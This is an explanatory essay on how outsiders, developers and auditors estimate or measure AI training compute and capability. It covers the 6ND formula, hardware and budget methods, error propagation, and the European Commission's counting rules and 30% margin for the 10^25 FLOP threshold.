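# When to Replace Proxy Estimates of AI Training Compute or Capability with Audited Measurements

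## Training compute, capability and the evidence for each

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers and regulators use it as a rough guide to how powerful a model is likely to be, partly because a developer can calculate it before the model exists. Outsiders rarely see the actual count, so they estimate it from evidence such as the size of a computing cluster or the length of a training run, and often use that estimate to infer what the model can do. Developers' records, direct tests and outside audits can replace these inferences, but each is harder to obtain and has its own flaws.

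The choice of evidence for training compute can have legal consequences. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that, under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its provider then has extra duties of evaluation, incident reporting and security. Suppose an outside research group estimates that a model took 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold, but the developer reports 8 × 10^24, a fifth below it. A regulator would have to decide which figure to believe and what evidence would settle the disagreement.

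The two numbers alone are not enough to settle that question. The research group has never seen the developer's logs, and the developer, which has them, has a good reason to report a figure below the limit. The group and the developer may also have counted different things, which needs to be checked before anyone weighs one figure against the other.

### What the figures count

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP per second is a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares the number of operations to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's operations per second to the car's speed. Professionals who write about these rules still confuse the two. WilmerHale's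 *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes training compute as the "cumulative number of floating point operations per second".

Writing FLOP per second instead of FLOP changes which models a limit covers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, at close to 10^15 FLOP per second. At that speed, one chip would need more than 300 years to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips at 40% of their peak speed would need about a month. Reaching a limit of 10^25 FLOP *per second* would take ten billion of these chips running at peak speed at once, so no model would ever be covered.

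In pre-training, a model gains general knowledge from a very large and varied dataset. Post-training covers later work on the same model, such as fine-tuning it on selected examples or rewarding answers that people prefer. Pre-training used to take nearly all the compute. Erben and colleagues estimate from published details that supervised fine-tuning, one post-training step, used about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Meta's Llama 3 405B. For DeepSeek-R1, a model built to reason step by step, they estimate that post-training took about 20% of the total compute, and they say they probably would not have predicted such a shift a year earlier.

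A compute total means little without its accounting boundary, the rule that says which computation counts towards it. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for this boundary. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and fine-tuning. The AI Act's recitals also count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that other models produce. The research group and the developer in the example could both be right if they were counting different things.

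Capability is harder to define and measure than training compute. It means what a model can do with suitable tools, prompts and time, and it has no unit. The European Commission considered listing the capabilities that make a model "general-purpose" but judged a precise list infeasible because the uses vary too much. A test score is evidence about capability but can greatly understate it, since a low score may come from a weak model or from testers putting in too little effort.

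### From cost to compute to capability

Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. People use it as a proxy to infer capability, which is harder to observe, mainly because of timing. A developer about to spend millions on a training run knows roughly how much computation it has bought, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

The evidence for using training compute as a proxy for capability is decent but limited. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models in which more training compute goes with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. But few people outside a laboratory care about perplexity as such. The same study reports that compute correlates only weakly with average performance over many tasks, and it predicts performance on any single task poorly. Post-training can also greatly improve a particular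 skill with little compute. In one experiment the study cites, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) went from 45% to 68% on a standard test of school mathematics, using about 2% of its original training compute. Algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods, also keeps reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model each year.

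The European Commission accepts that compute is an "imperfect proxy", and its own examples show one way it fails. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP has used ten times the compute threshold for a general-purpose model, but it does not count as one if it can only transcribe speech. Pistillo and colleagues seem right to conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and that risk should be judged through that scrutiny.

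All this assumes that someone knows the compute, which an outsider usually has to estimate from other proxies. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how that research group does this for its public database of notable models. Jaime Sevilla, who began the collection with a colleague, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024) that the work involves "a lot of guesswork" about which cluster and chips the developer used, and for how long.

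Plausible errors in an estimate's assumptions can compound. Suppose an outsider hears that a training run cost $30 million and assumes a price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives 15 million chip-hours. If the chips peak at 10^15 FLOP per second and the outsider assumes a utilisation of 40% (the share of peak speed that the run achieves), the estimate is about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. But if the price was $3, utilisation was 30%, and a quarter of the money went on experiments outside the final run, the true total was 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The assumptions alone made the estimate too high by a factor of 2.7.

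Inferring capability from that total carries over its error and adds more, because compute and capability are only loosely linked. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, a factor of 2.7 is about eight months of growth, enough to make a trailing model look like a leading one.

When a developer releases almost no information about a model, Epoch AI sometimes infers its training compute by comparing its scores on public tests with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch AI warns researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute relates to test scores. Regulators should likewise not treat them as new evidence of capability, because that would count the same scores twice.

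### Four grades of evidence

An **outside estimate** is a figure that someone without access to the developer's records infers from public information. Its strengths are that it is often available for models whose developers have said nothing, and that its author usually states the assumptions. Its weakness is that it depends on the many guesses just described.

A **disclosed figure** is one that the developer states and no independent party has checked. It draws on the developer's knowledge of which chips it used and for how long. Epoch AI gives directly reported figures its highest confidence grade because it sees little room for error. That is reasonable if the only concern is a wrong guess about hardware, but it doesn't account for a developer that lies or draws the accounting boundary where it is convenient. Readers also can't tell from the figure alone whether it is a total from the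 logs, the result of a formula, or a forecast that nobody updated after the run. Erben and colleagues note that developers who report compute seldom comment on their method.

A **measurement** comes from records or tests. Measuring compute means working from logs of the chips and hours used, or from the model's size and the amount of data it processed. Measuring capability means running the model on tasks and scoring the results. The advantage of a measurement is that another person could trace its inputs and recompute it, though it is not perfectly accurate. Erben and colleagues compared the two standard ways of calculating compute across 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They stress that both methods give approximations.

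An **audited measurement** is one that an independent party has checked against the underlying records or by its own tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, and gives a training compute figure as its example. The paper argues for auditing because companies have access but lack credibility when they report on themselves, while outside assessors may be free of conflicts of interest but see too little to judge. An auditor would have both access and independence. How much an audit adds depends on how thorough it is, and the paper proposes four levels of assurance, from one where auditors rely heavily on what the company provides to one where they could rule out material deception. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues think the upper two levels are not yet feasible.

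Even a precise measurement is unaudited if only the developer has checked it. A developer could log every chip for every second of a run and announce a total of 8.13 × 10^24 FLOP, but the precision of that figure would give an outsider no reason to think that the logs are complete or that the figure matches them. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for two calculations by different methods and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, but they concede that this would not detect fraud, since the developer supplies the inputs to both. To check the claim directly, the authority or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware.

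An audit can be quite imprecise and still be useful. If an auditor can establish only that the total lies between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24, that range is enough to answer the legal question.

The same grades of evidence apply to capability. An analyst may infer it from compute, a company may publish a score, a tester may run the model under recorded conditions, and an independent body may run its own tests with proper access. Brundage and colleagues cite independent pre-deployment tests in which British and American government institutes found safety problems, which the developers fixed before release.

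### Random error, bias and errors stated as factors

Random error varies from one measurement to the next and shrinks with averaging. Suppose an engineer samples the utilisation of a cluster whose true average is 40%, and single readings are typically off by 4 percentage points in either direction. The mean of 16 independent readings will typically be off by 1 point, because averaging divides the error by the square root of the number of readings.

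Bias shifts measurements in one direction, and taking more of them does not reduce it. Suppose the developer's logs leave out post-training, and post-training took 20% of all the compute, the share that Erben and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1. The logged total would then be 20% too low however many readings went into it, and a logged 8 × 10^24 would mean a true total of 10^25, exactly at the legal limit. To find the gap, somebody has to check what the logs cover. Outside estimates can be biased in the same way. If five analysts all start from the same wrong press report about a cluster, their estimates will agree closely, but averaging them will not remove the shared error.

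A confidence interval shows how far off a figure may plausibly be. A 90% interval comes from a method whose ranges should contain the true value about nine times in ten. Epoch AI uses 90% intervals in its database, in three grades: within a factor of 3 ("Confident"), 10 ("Likely") or 31 ("Speculative"). Its example of a "Speculative" figure is GPT-4, whose compute it had to piece together from second-hand reports. If the research group's figure of 2 × 10^25 were graded "Confident", the interval would run from about 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25. That range includes both the legal limit and the developer's figure, so the two parties have not yet contradicted each other. However, an interval covers only the errors its makers allowed for, and an unsuspected bias can put the true value well outside it.

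These errors multiply because training compute is the product of the number of chips, their speed, the hours they ran and their utilisation. If the figure for any one of these is 30% too high, so is the total, whatever its size. Epoch AI writes its narrowest grade as "±3x", which means the range runs from one third of the estimate to three times the estimate. It can't mean adding and subtracting three times the estimate, because the lower end would then be negative. The range is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, where each step of 1 is a factor of ten. An estimate of 2 × 10^25 operations is at 25.3 on that scale, with the ends of its range at 24.8 and 25.8 and the legal limit at 25.

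Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, which makes it easier to see how errors combine. The three errors in the invented $30 million case were factors of 1.5, 1.33 and 1.33, and they multiplied to 2.7 because they were all in the same direction. Independent errors of that typical size, each as likely to be high as low, would partly cancel, and the typical combined error would be a factor of about 1.8.

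Erben and colleagues argue that because compute thresholds work in orders of magnitude, mistaking a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for one of 4 × 10^25 makes little practical difference. That is true for most models, but a developer reporting 8 × 10^24 FLOP would reach the 10^25 limit if the true figure were only 25% higher.

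## Estimating training compute from outside

The accuracy of an outside estimate depends mostly on what the developer has published. If the developer has given the model's size and the amount of text it trained on, an analyst can use them to calculate the number of arithmetic operations. If there are only reports about chips and dates, or about a budget, the analyst has to estimate compute from the hardware. If there is no such information, the model's test scores may be the only evidence. Often there is not enough information for any of these methods. Epoch AI's database covers 3,731 models but has a compute figure for only 1,429.

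### Counting from parameters and data

Counting operations is simplest for a dense transformer. The transformer is the network design behind most large language models, and a dense one uses all its parameters on every token (a word or part of a word). Nearly every parameter is a weight. For each token, each weight multiplies one incoming number, and the network adds the result to a running sum. The forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, therefore takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, one for the multiplication and one for the addition.

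Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights so that the prediction improves. Each layer of the network requires two calculations here. One finds how the error depends on the layer's weights, so that training can adjust them. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, because those came from the layer before, which needs the result for its own adjustment. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass did, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter per token. The sum is 6, and for N parameters and D tokens the total is

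C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per training token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over half the European limit. Some papers count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, which halves the total, so anyone who copies a published count has to check which convention it uses.

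The formula leaves out part of the work of attention, the step in which the network compares each token with the ones before it. These comparisons use no weights, so they aren't counted in N, and their number grows with the context, the length of text the model reads at once. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used contexts of 1,024 tokens and could ignore them. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open model for writing code, derives the missing term as 6SdL per token, where S is the context length, d the width of the network and L the number of layers. For a standard transformer, this equals S/(12d) times the 6N already counted. A 100-billion-parameter model might have 80 layers and a width of 10,240. With a context of 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 7% to that model's total, which hardly matters. With 131,072 tokens, it more than doubles the total for any part of training that uses contexts that long.

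A smaller error comes from counting parameters that aren't used in multiplication. Epoch AI works through the original transformer layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. Putting the model's 213 million parameters into 6ND gives 9.6 × 10^18, nearly 40% more. The estimate is too high because about 62 million of those parameters are in tables that turn words into numbers, and looking up an entry takes no multiplication. In today's much larger models, these tables hold a far smaller share of the parameters.

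Sparse models can cause much larger errors. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, N should be the number of active parameters, meaning the parameters used to process each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion per token, putting the total into the formula overstates the compute by a factor of 20.

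The 6ND formula is hard to use on models whose developers keep the parameter count secret. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, infers size by asking a model 1,400 factual questions, from well known to very obscure, on the premise that a model must use parameters to store facts it could not work out. Li fitted the scores of 93 open models to their known sizes and used the fit to estimate the sizes of closed ones, with a 90% interval of about a factor of 3 either way. Models that often refuse to answer look smaller than they are. The common alternative, inferring size from how fast and how cheaply a company serves the model, is off by a factor of 2 or more by Li's account. But in mixture-of-experts models, the scores follow total parameters better than active ones (an R² of 0.67 against 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and 6ND uses active parameters. *Inferring the Size of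 Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) tries to infer size from passages of text that a model has memorised. Neither method estimates D, the number of training tokens, which the formula also requires.

D is the number of tokens the model processed, which is larger than the dataset if the developer went through the data more than once. If a model trains on five trillion tokens twice, D is ten trillion. Epoch AI has the number of passes for 809 of its 3,731 models, and the estimate is halved if it assumes one pass when there were two.

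Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the better ones more likely, fits the formula poorly. Writing a token takes a forward pass, 2N, and learning from it takes another 6N. A token that the model both writes and learns from therefore takes about 8N, while one that the developer throws away still takes 2N. Outsiders seldom know how many tokens of each kind there were. This mattered little while post-training was a small share of total compute, as it usually was until about September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). It also mentions an estimate that post-training compute could then grow tenfold every four months. Growth that fast can't last, but after even a year of it, an estimate that counted only pre-training would be badly incomplete.

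### Working from the hardware

The second method needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

OpenAI reported that Image GPT, an image model from 2020, trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days, where one V100-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* uses a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 30%. Multiplying these by the number of V100-days and the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

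OpenAI supplied only the chip-days, so Epoch AI had to guess the number format. The format determines a chip's peak speed, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. Epoch AI chose 16-bit numbers because it assumed a large company in 2020 would have used them. For MedBERT, a medical model trained for a week on a single V100, the same uncertainty could change the compute estimate fourfold. The H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, so a wrong guess between the two for a recent model puts the estimate off by a factor of about 2, before any other errors.

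Utilisation is usually the weakest input. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and few workloads divide evenly enough to keep every part of a chip busy. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, though the examples in its older guide range from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Published figures can also mislead because engineers define utilisation in two ways. One definition counts everything the chips calculate, including work they repeat to save memory, and the other counts only what the training mathematically requires. Epoch AI prefers the second but has it for only 63 models.

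The two methods tend to agree when both can be used. For Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, 6ND gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta also reported 1.72 million chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, which gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The two estimates match if utilisation was 43%. In Epoch AI's comparison of a few models, the two estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7. But the comparison is only possible for well-documented models, so it shows little about how accurate either method is when most of the inputs are guesses.

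When the number of chips is unknown, an analyst can sometimes estimate it from a site's power supply. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power draw by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and the network, then by a second factor for cooling and other losses. That second factor averaged 1.14 at specialised AI data centres in 2023. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so each one needs about 1,450 watts in total, and a 100-megawatt site could power about 69,000 of them.

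A developer may use only part of a site's capacity for a given model, so treating that capacity as the model's training compute can overstate it. The error is larger with a company's whole fleet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A million H100s would be enough for dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once, and in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

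### Starting from a budget

To estimate compute from a budget, the analyst first divides spending by the price of a chip-hour, then applies the hardware method to the resulting chip-hours. The hypothetical $30 million run in the previous section showed how the errors build up. In practice, the worst problem is often that it is unclear what "cost" includes.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, and that the final training run used up $40 million in hardware value and electricity. Including experiments, they put the hardware cost of developing the model at $90 million. A news report could give any of these figures as the cost of GPT-4, and an analyst who divided each by the same hourly hardware price would get compute estimates that differed by up to a factor of 20.

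The hourly price used to convert a training cost into chip-hours has to be on the same basis as that cost. Cottier and colleagues found that costs based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average as costs based on owning the hardware. So if a developer that owns its chips says that a run cost $50 million, dividing by a rental price of $2 gives 25 million chip-hours, when the true number may be nearer 50 million. If the stated cost also includes experiments, the estimate for the final run will be too high instead. Cottier and colleagues assume that a whole development project uses between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run.

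Epoch AI estimated some of the figures in its mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP from training costs. For Mistral Large, it used a known training cost and prices from the cloud provider Scaleway to estimate 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the cloud price had been 15% higher, the estimate would have fallen below 10^25 FLOP. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had only comments from Anthropic suggesting a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars, from which it estimated a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The top of that range is about nine times the bottom, but even the bottom is slightly above 10^25 FLOP.

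Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) can be used to check spending as a proxy for compute, though for whole fleets rather than single training runs. OpenAI's cloud spending implies that it had 1.64 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, while the electrical power it disclosed implies 1.74 million. For the end of 2024, the spending estimate is about a third higher than the power estimate. The two kinds of evidence agree less closely for Anthropic. Its reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's power capacity at the end of that year at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have paid less for its chips or added most of them late in the year, or the two reports may have counted different things.

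### Reading compute off test scores

When Epoch AI has to infer a model's training compute from public test scores, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute for each test, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve matches the model's score and takes the median across the tests. Because methods improve, it fits the curves only to models that use compute at least as efficiently as Meta's Llama 3 family.

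Epoch AI tested this method by holding out models with known compute and estimating their compute as if it were undocumented. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, and a Llama 3 model that took 6.3 × 10^24 was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. Both models were below the European limit, but their estimates were above it. An S-shaped curve is also nearly flat at the top, so when models score close to full marks, a difference of a point or two can correspond to a very large difference in compute.

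The method's weakest point is its assumption that the undocumented model turns compute into scores about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more work into post-training a smaller model, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks. Ranking the two models' compute by their scores would probably have given the wrong order. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores may be related to compute differently.

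Using the curve to estimate compute from scores also makes any later comparison of compute with capability circular. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to get the same scores from half the compute. The estimate for its model would still be the full amount, so in the database the model would look exactly as efficient as its predecessors. If a researcher then plotted scores against compute, the model would lie close to the curve because Epoch AI had used the curve to estimate its compute. The relationship would look tighter than it is, and the plot wouldn't show the laboratory's improvement.

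### GPT-4.5 and the combination of errors

Epoch AI's cost estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, shows how much the treatment of uncertainty matters. Epoch AI based the estimate on the size of the cluster and the length of the run, because it had better evidence about those than about the total FLOP. It estimated the cluster size partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. For each input, it gave a 10th and a 90th percentile, meaning it saw a 10% chance that the true value was below the range and a 10% chance that it was above.

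The obvious way to combine the ranges is to multiply the low ends together and the high ends together. The table compares the results with the ranges obtained by assuming the inputs are independent.

| Quantity | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 2.5 |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 1.8 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3 | 2.0 |
| Chip-hours, ends multiplied | 86 million | 396 million | 4.6 |
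| Chip-hours, independent inputs | 107 million | 320 million | 3.0 |
| Cost, ends multiplied | $130 million | $1.2 billion | 9.2 |
| Cost, independent inputs | $205 million | $750 million | 3.7 |

Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together makes the range too wide. There is a 10% chance that the cluster had fewer than 40,000 chips and a 10% chance that the run was shorter than 90 days, but if the two are independent, the chance of both is only 1%. So although each input was an 80% range, the resulting range of 86 to 396 million chip-hours covers about 92% of the probability.

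We can calculate a proper 80% range by assuming that the two inputs are independent and lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow the usual bell curve. The combined width on the logarithmic scale is then the square root of the sum of the squared input widths. The natural logarithms of 2.5 and 1.83 are 0.92 and 0.61, so the combined width is √(0.92² + 0.61²) = 1.10, which corresponds to a factor of 3.0 on either side of the middle. The middle of the range is 185 million chip-hours, based on the inputs' midpoints on the logarithmic scale, about 63,000 chips and 122 days.

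The factor of 3.0 assumes that the two inputs are independent, which may not be a very good assumption here. If OpenAI had planned a fixed amount of training, a larger cluster would have finished sooner, so the inputs would be negatively correlated. A correlation of −0.5 would reduce the factor to 2.2. If instead one over-optimistic source had inflated both inputs, a correlation of +0.5 would raise it to 3.8. The factor reaches the full 4.6 only with a perfect positive correlation.

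Converting the chip-hours to FLOP with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and Epoch AI's utilisation estimate of 30–50%, also treated as an 80% range, gives 1.4 × 10^26 to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, with a midpoint of 2.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, about a quarter of that midpoint, because Epoch AI inferred the figure from test scores. The hardware figure seems better because it starts from evidence about an actual site, but it assumes that the whole cluster worked on this one run from beginning to end. Despite the disagreement, both figures are well above the European limit of 10^25 FLOP.

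### How Epoch AI ranks and grades its estimates

Epoch AI uses a directly reported figure when there is one. Otherwise, it prefers counting operations to calculating from hardware, because counting doesn't require a guess about utilisation. It falls back on test scores when details of the model, the data and the hardware are all scarce. Its older guide recommends doing both calculations where possible and comparing the results. The guide also warns against profilers, programs meant to measure a model's operations as it runs, because the ones Epoch tried gave wrong answers when the backward pass was included.

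The grade depends on what Epoch AI had to assume. If utilisation is the only guess, the estimate is still "Confident", since 30–50% is a narrow range compared with a factor of 3. If the number format is also uncertain, the grade can drop to "Likely". An estimate based mostly on plausible ranges for hardware and training time is usually "Speculative". According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, each grade has stood for a 90% interval only since June 2024. Each model gets a single grade for compute, parameters and dataset size, set by the least certain of the three, so a low grade may reflect doubt about parameters or dataset size rather than compute.

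### Errors that many estimates share

Each grade describes one model, but the errors behind the grades often have the same source. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated the cost of 124 models from their training compute, assuming 35% utilisation and a two-year hardware life for all of them. If the real utilisation was 50%, all of those cost estimates are 43% too high.

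If the assumption of 35% utilization is off by the same factor for every model, the growth rate is unaffected, because the factor cancels when one model's cost is divided by another's. The study found that costs grew about threefold a year, and it treats that rate as more reliable than any single figure. But if developers got better at keeping their chips busy between 2009 and 2022, the assumption distorted the growth rate as well.

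Some estimates inherit errors from other estimates. The developer of Inflection-2.5 said that it used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI's uncertain estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24, and any error in the first figure carries over to the second. Epoch AI instead entered 1.0 × 10^25, reasoning that the model must have used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's chips also takes its figures for Nvidia servers from the OpenAI estimate, so a mistake there would shift the estimates for both companies in the same direction. Epoch AI does allow for some shared error. Its model gives Anthropic's reported spending for 2024 and for 2025 a correlation of 0.5, because both figures came from the same news outlet.

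Errors shared across estimates partly cancel when models or companies are compared with each other, so these comparisons are more reliable than the separate intervals suggest. The errors do not cancel when an estimate is compared with a fixed legal limit. Suppose an analyst assumes 40% utilisation for twenty models, but the real figure was 30% for all of them. Every estimate is then a third too high, and any model whose true total was between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP appears to exceed a limit of 10^25.

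## Measuring training compute from a developer's records

A developer can replace most of an outsider's guesses with records it routinely keeps when running a cluster. The scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, logs which chips each job used and for how long. The training software logs the number of tokens in each step and how long the step took. Together, these logs give the chip-hours of a single run and the speed the chips achieved, whereas an outsider may know only the size of the site.

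The logs also record work that leaves no trace in the finished model. The earlier example, a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, needs 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the developer trains it on 8,000 H100 chips for 24 days. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates, and assumed a utilisation of 40%, would estimate 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The gap has two causes, both recorded in the developer's logs. Faults left the cluster idle for 5% of the time, and after several crashes the engineers went back to a saved copy of the model, so the chips processed half a trillion tokens again. In total, the chips performed about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, of which 3 × 10^23 repeated lost work.

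Both 6.0 and 6.3 are accurate. The right total depends on whether repeated work counts, which the logs don't determine. The same problem arises with much larger items. The developer may have abandoned several trial runs before the final one, spent months on post-training, and used another model to write part of the training set. It has records of all this, but someone has to decide which items to include in the total.

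### What the European Commission counts

In an annex to its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission tells providers what to count as training compute and gives the term two meanings. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it covers only computation that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. For a model with systemic risk, and for any check on whether a model is one, it covers the cumulative amount, so this broader meaning applies to the limit of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission considered it infeasible to list everything that belongs in the cumulative amount, because training methods vary so much and change so fast. As a general rule, it says providers should account for all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

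Under the annex, if the public cannot access synthetic data, the provider counts the forward passes that generated it, including those for data it discarded. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts all 100, since it needed all of them to find those 10. A provider that merges the weights of several models, or starts from existing weights, also counts the compute used to train those weights.

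A provider may leave out the compute for:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may look no different from other public data;
- evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and other diagnostic work;
- research that improved the model only through what people learned from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data;
- training a parent model for distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one;
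- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning;
- recomputing activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, to save memory.

The last item can be large. The backward pass needs the activations, and storing them takes a lot of memory, so some developers discard them and calculate them again. If a developer does this for the whole network, it runs the forward pass twice, and the chips perform 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. A count of everything the chips did is then a third higher than the count the Commission accepts.

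The list excludes training a reward model but does not mention running one, which seems to count under the general rule. It also does not mention training steps lost in a crash. Those steps contributed nothing to the finished model, so the developer with the faulty cluster could probably report 6.0 × 10^24.

### Two ways to calculate the total

Providers may track the hardware or count operations from the model's design. The Commission writes the hardware formula as

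C = N · L · H · U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of a chip and U the average utilisation. Outsiders use the same formula, but a developer can measure U. In the invented run, U has to be the average over all 24 days, including the idle time, which makes it 38% and gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the number of chips changed during the run, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If the cluster mixed several types of chip, H is an average weighted by the number of each.

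The Commission's example shows how much measuring utilisation can change a compute estimate. For a language model that took 370,000 H100 chip-hours to train, the Commission had no utilisation figure, so it assumed 50% and estimated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 35% utilisation, the total would be 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The product of H and U is the speed that the chips achieved, so a developer that logs this speed needs neither of them. Mistakes can occur when H and U come from different sources. If engineers measured 40% utilisation against the chip's peak for 16-bit numbers, and a colleague multiplies it by the peak for 8-bit numbers, the calculated total doubles.

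The Commission counts operations the same way whatever the number format, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one. For a given model size and dataset, switching to 8-bit numbers therefore leaves the total unchanged, though the run can finish in about half the time. This rule seems sensible, because otherwise a developer could lower its count by choosing a less precise format. A side effect is that comparing two developers' chip-hours requires knowing which formats they used.

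The alternative is to count operations from the architecture:

C = number of passes × operations per full pass

For large dense transformers, the Commission accepts the approximation C ≈ 6 · P · D, where C is the compute for the forward and backward passes, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats. A developer knows P exactly and can read D from its logs. In one of the Commission's examples, a model went through a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, so a provider that used the dataset size as D would underestimate compute by a factor of 164.

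A footnote defines a "large" model as one with many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. This looks like a mistake. The test is meant to ensure that the attention compute the shortcut omits is negligible, but the omitted share depends on the network's width, not on the number of parameters. With a context of 131,072 tokens, the earlier 100-billion-parameter example passes the footnote's test by a factor of about nine million, even though attention more than doubles its compute. A provider that relied on the footnote could produce an estimate far outside any reasonable margin of error.

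Erben and colleagues had recommended that providers report both calculations and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. The Commission instead lets providers choose one method. If the two figures differ by a factor of 1.4, the geometric mean is within a factor of about 1.18 of each. Averaging makes sense when the calculations are noisy estimates of the same quantity, but often they aren't. In the invented run, the hardware total includes the repeated work and the token total doesn't. Their geometric mean, 6.1 × 10^24, measures neither the work the chips did nor the work that went into the model.

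### Thirty per cent of the reported estimate

A provider may use any method if, in its best judgement, the result is "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The margin is a percentage of the reported figure, so if a provider reports R, the true total should lie between 0.7R and 1.3R. For a reported 8.0 × 10^24, the range is 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, so the provider could stay within the margin and still have a model over the limit. If the 30% applied to the true total instead, the top of the range would be 1.14 × 10^25.

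The whole range lies below 10^25 FLOP only if the provider reports 7.7 × 10^24 or less, and above it only if the provider reports at least 1.43 × 10^25. An estimate between these figures can meet the Commission's accuracy standard without showing which side of the limit the model is on.

The margin is "overall", so it applies to the total. If the true value of each of the four inputs to the hardware formula were 30% above what the provider reported, the true total would be 2.9 times the reported one. The errors in the inputs therefore have to be much smaller than 30%, or at least partly cancel.

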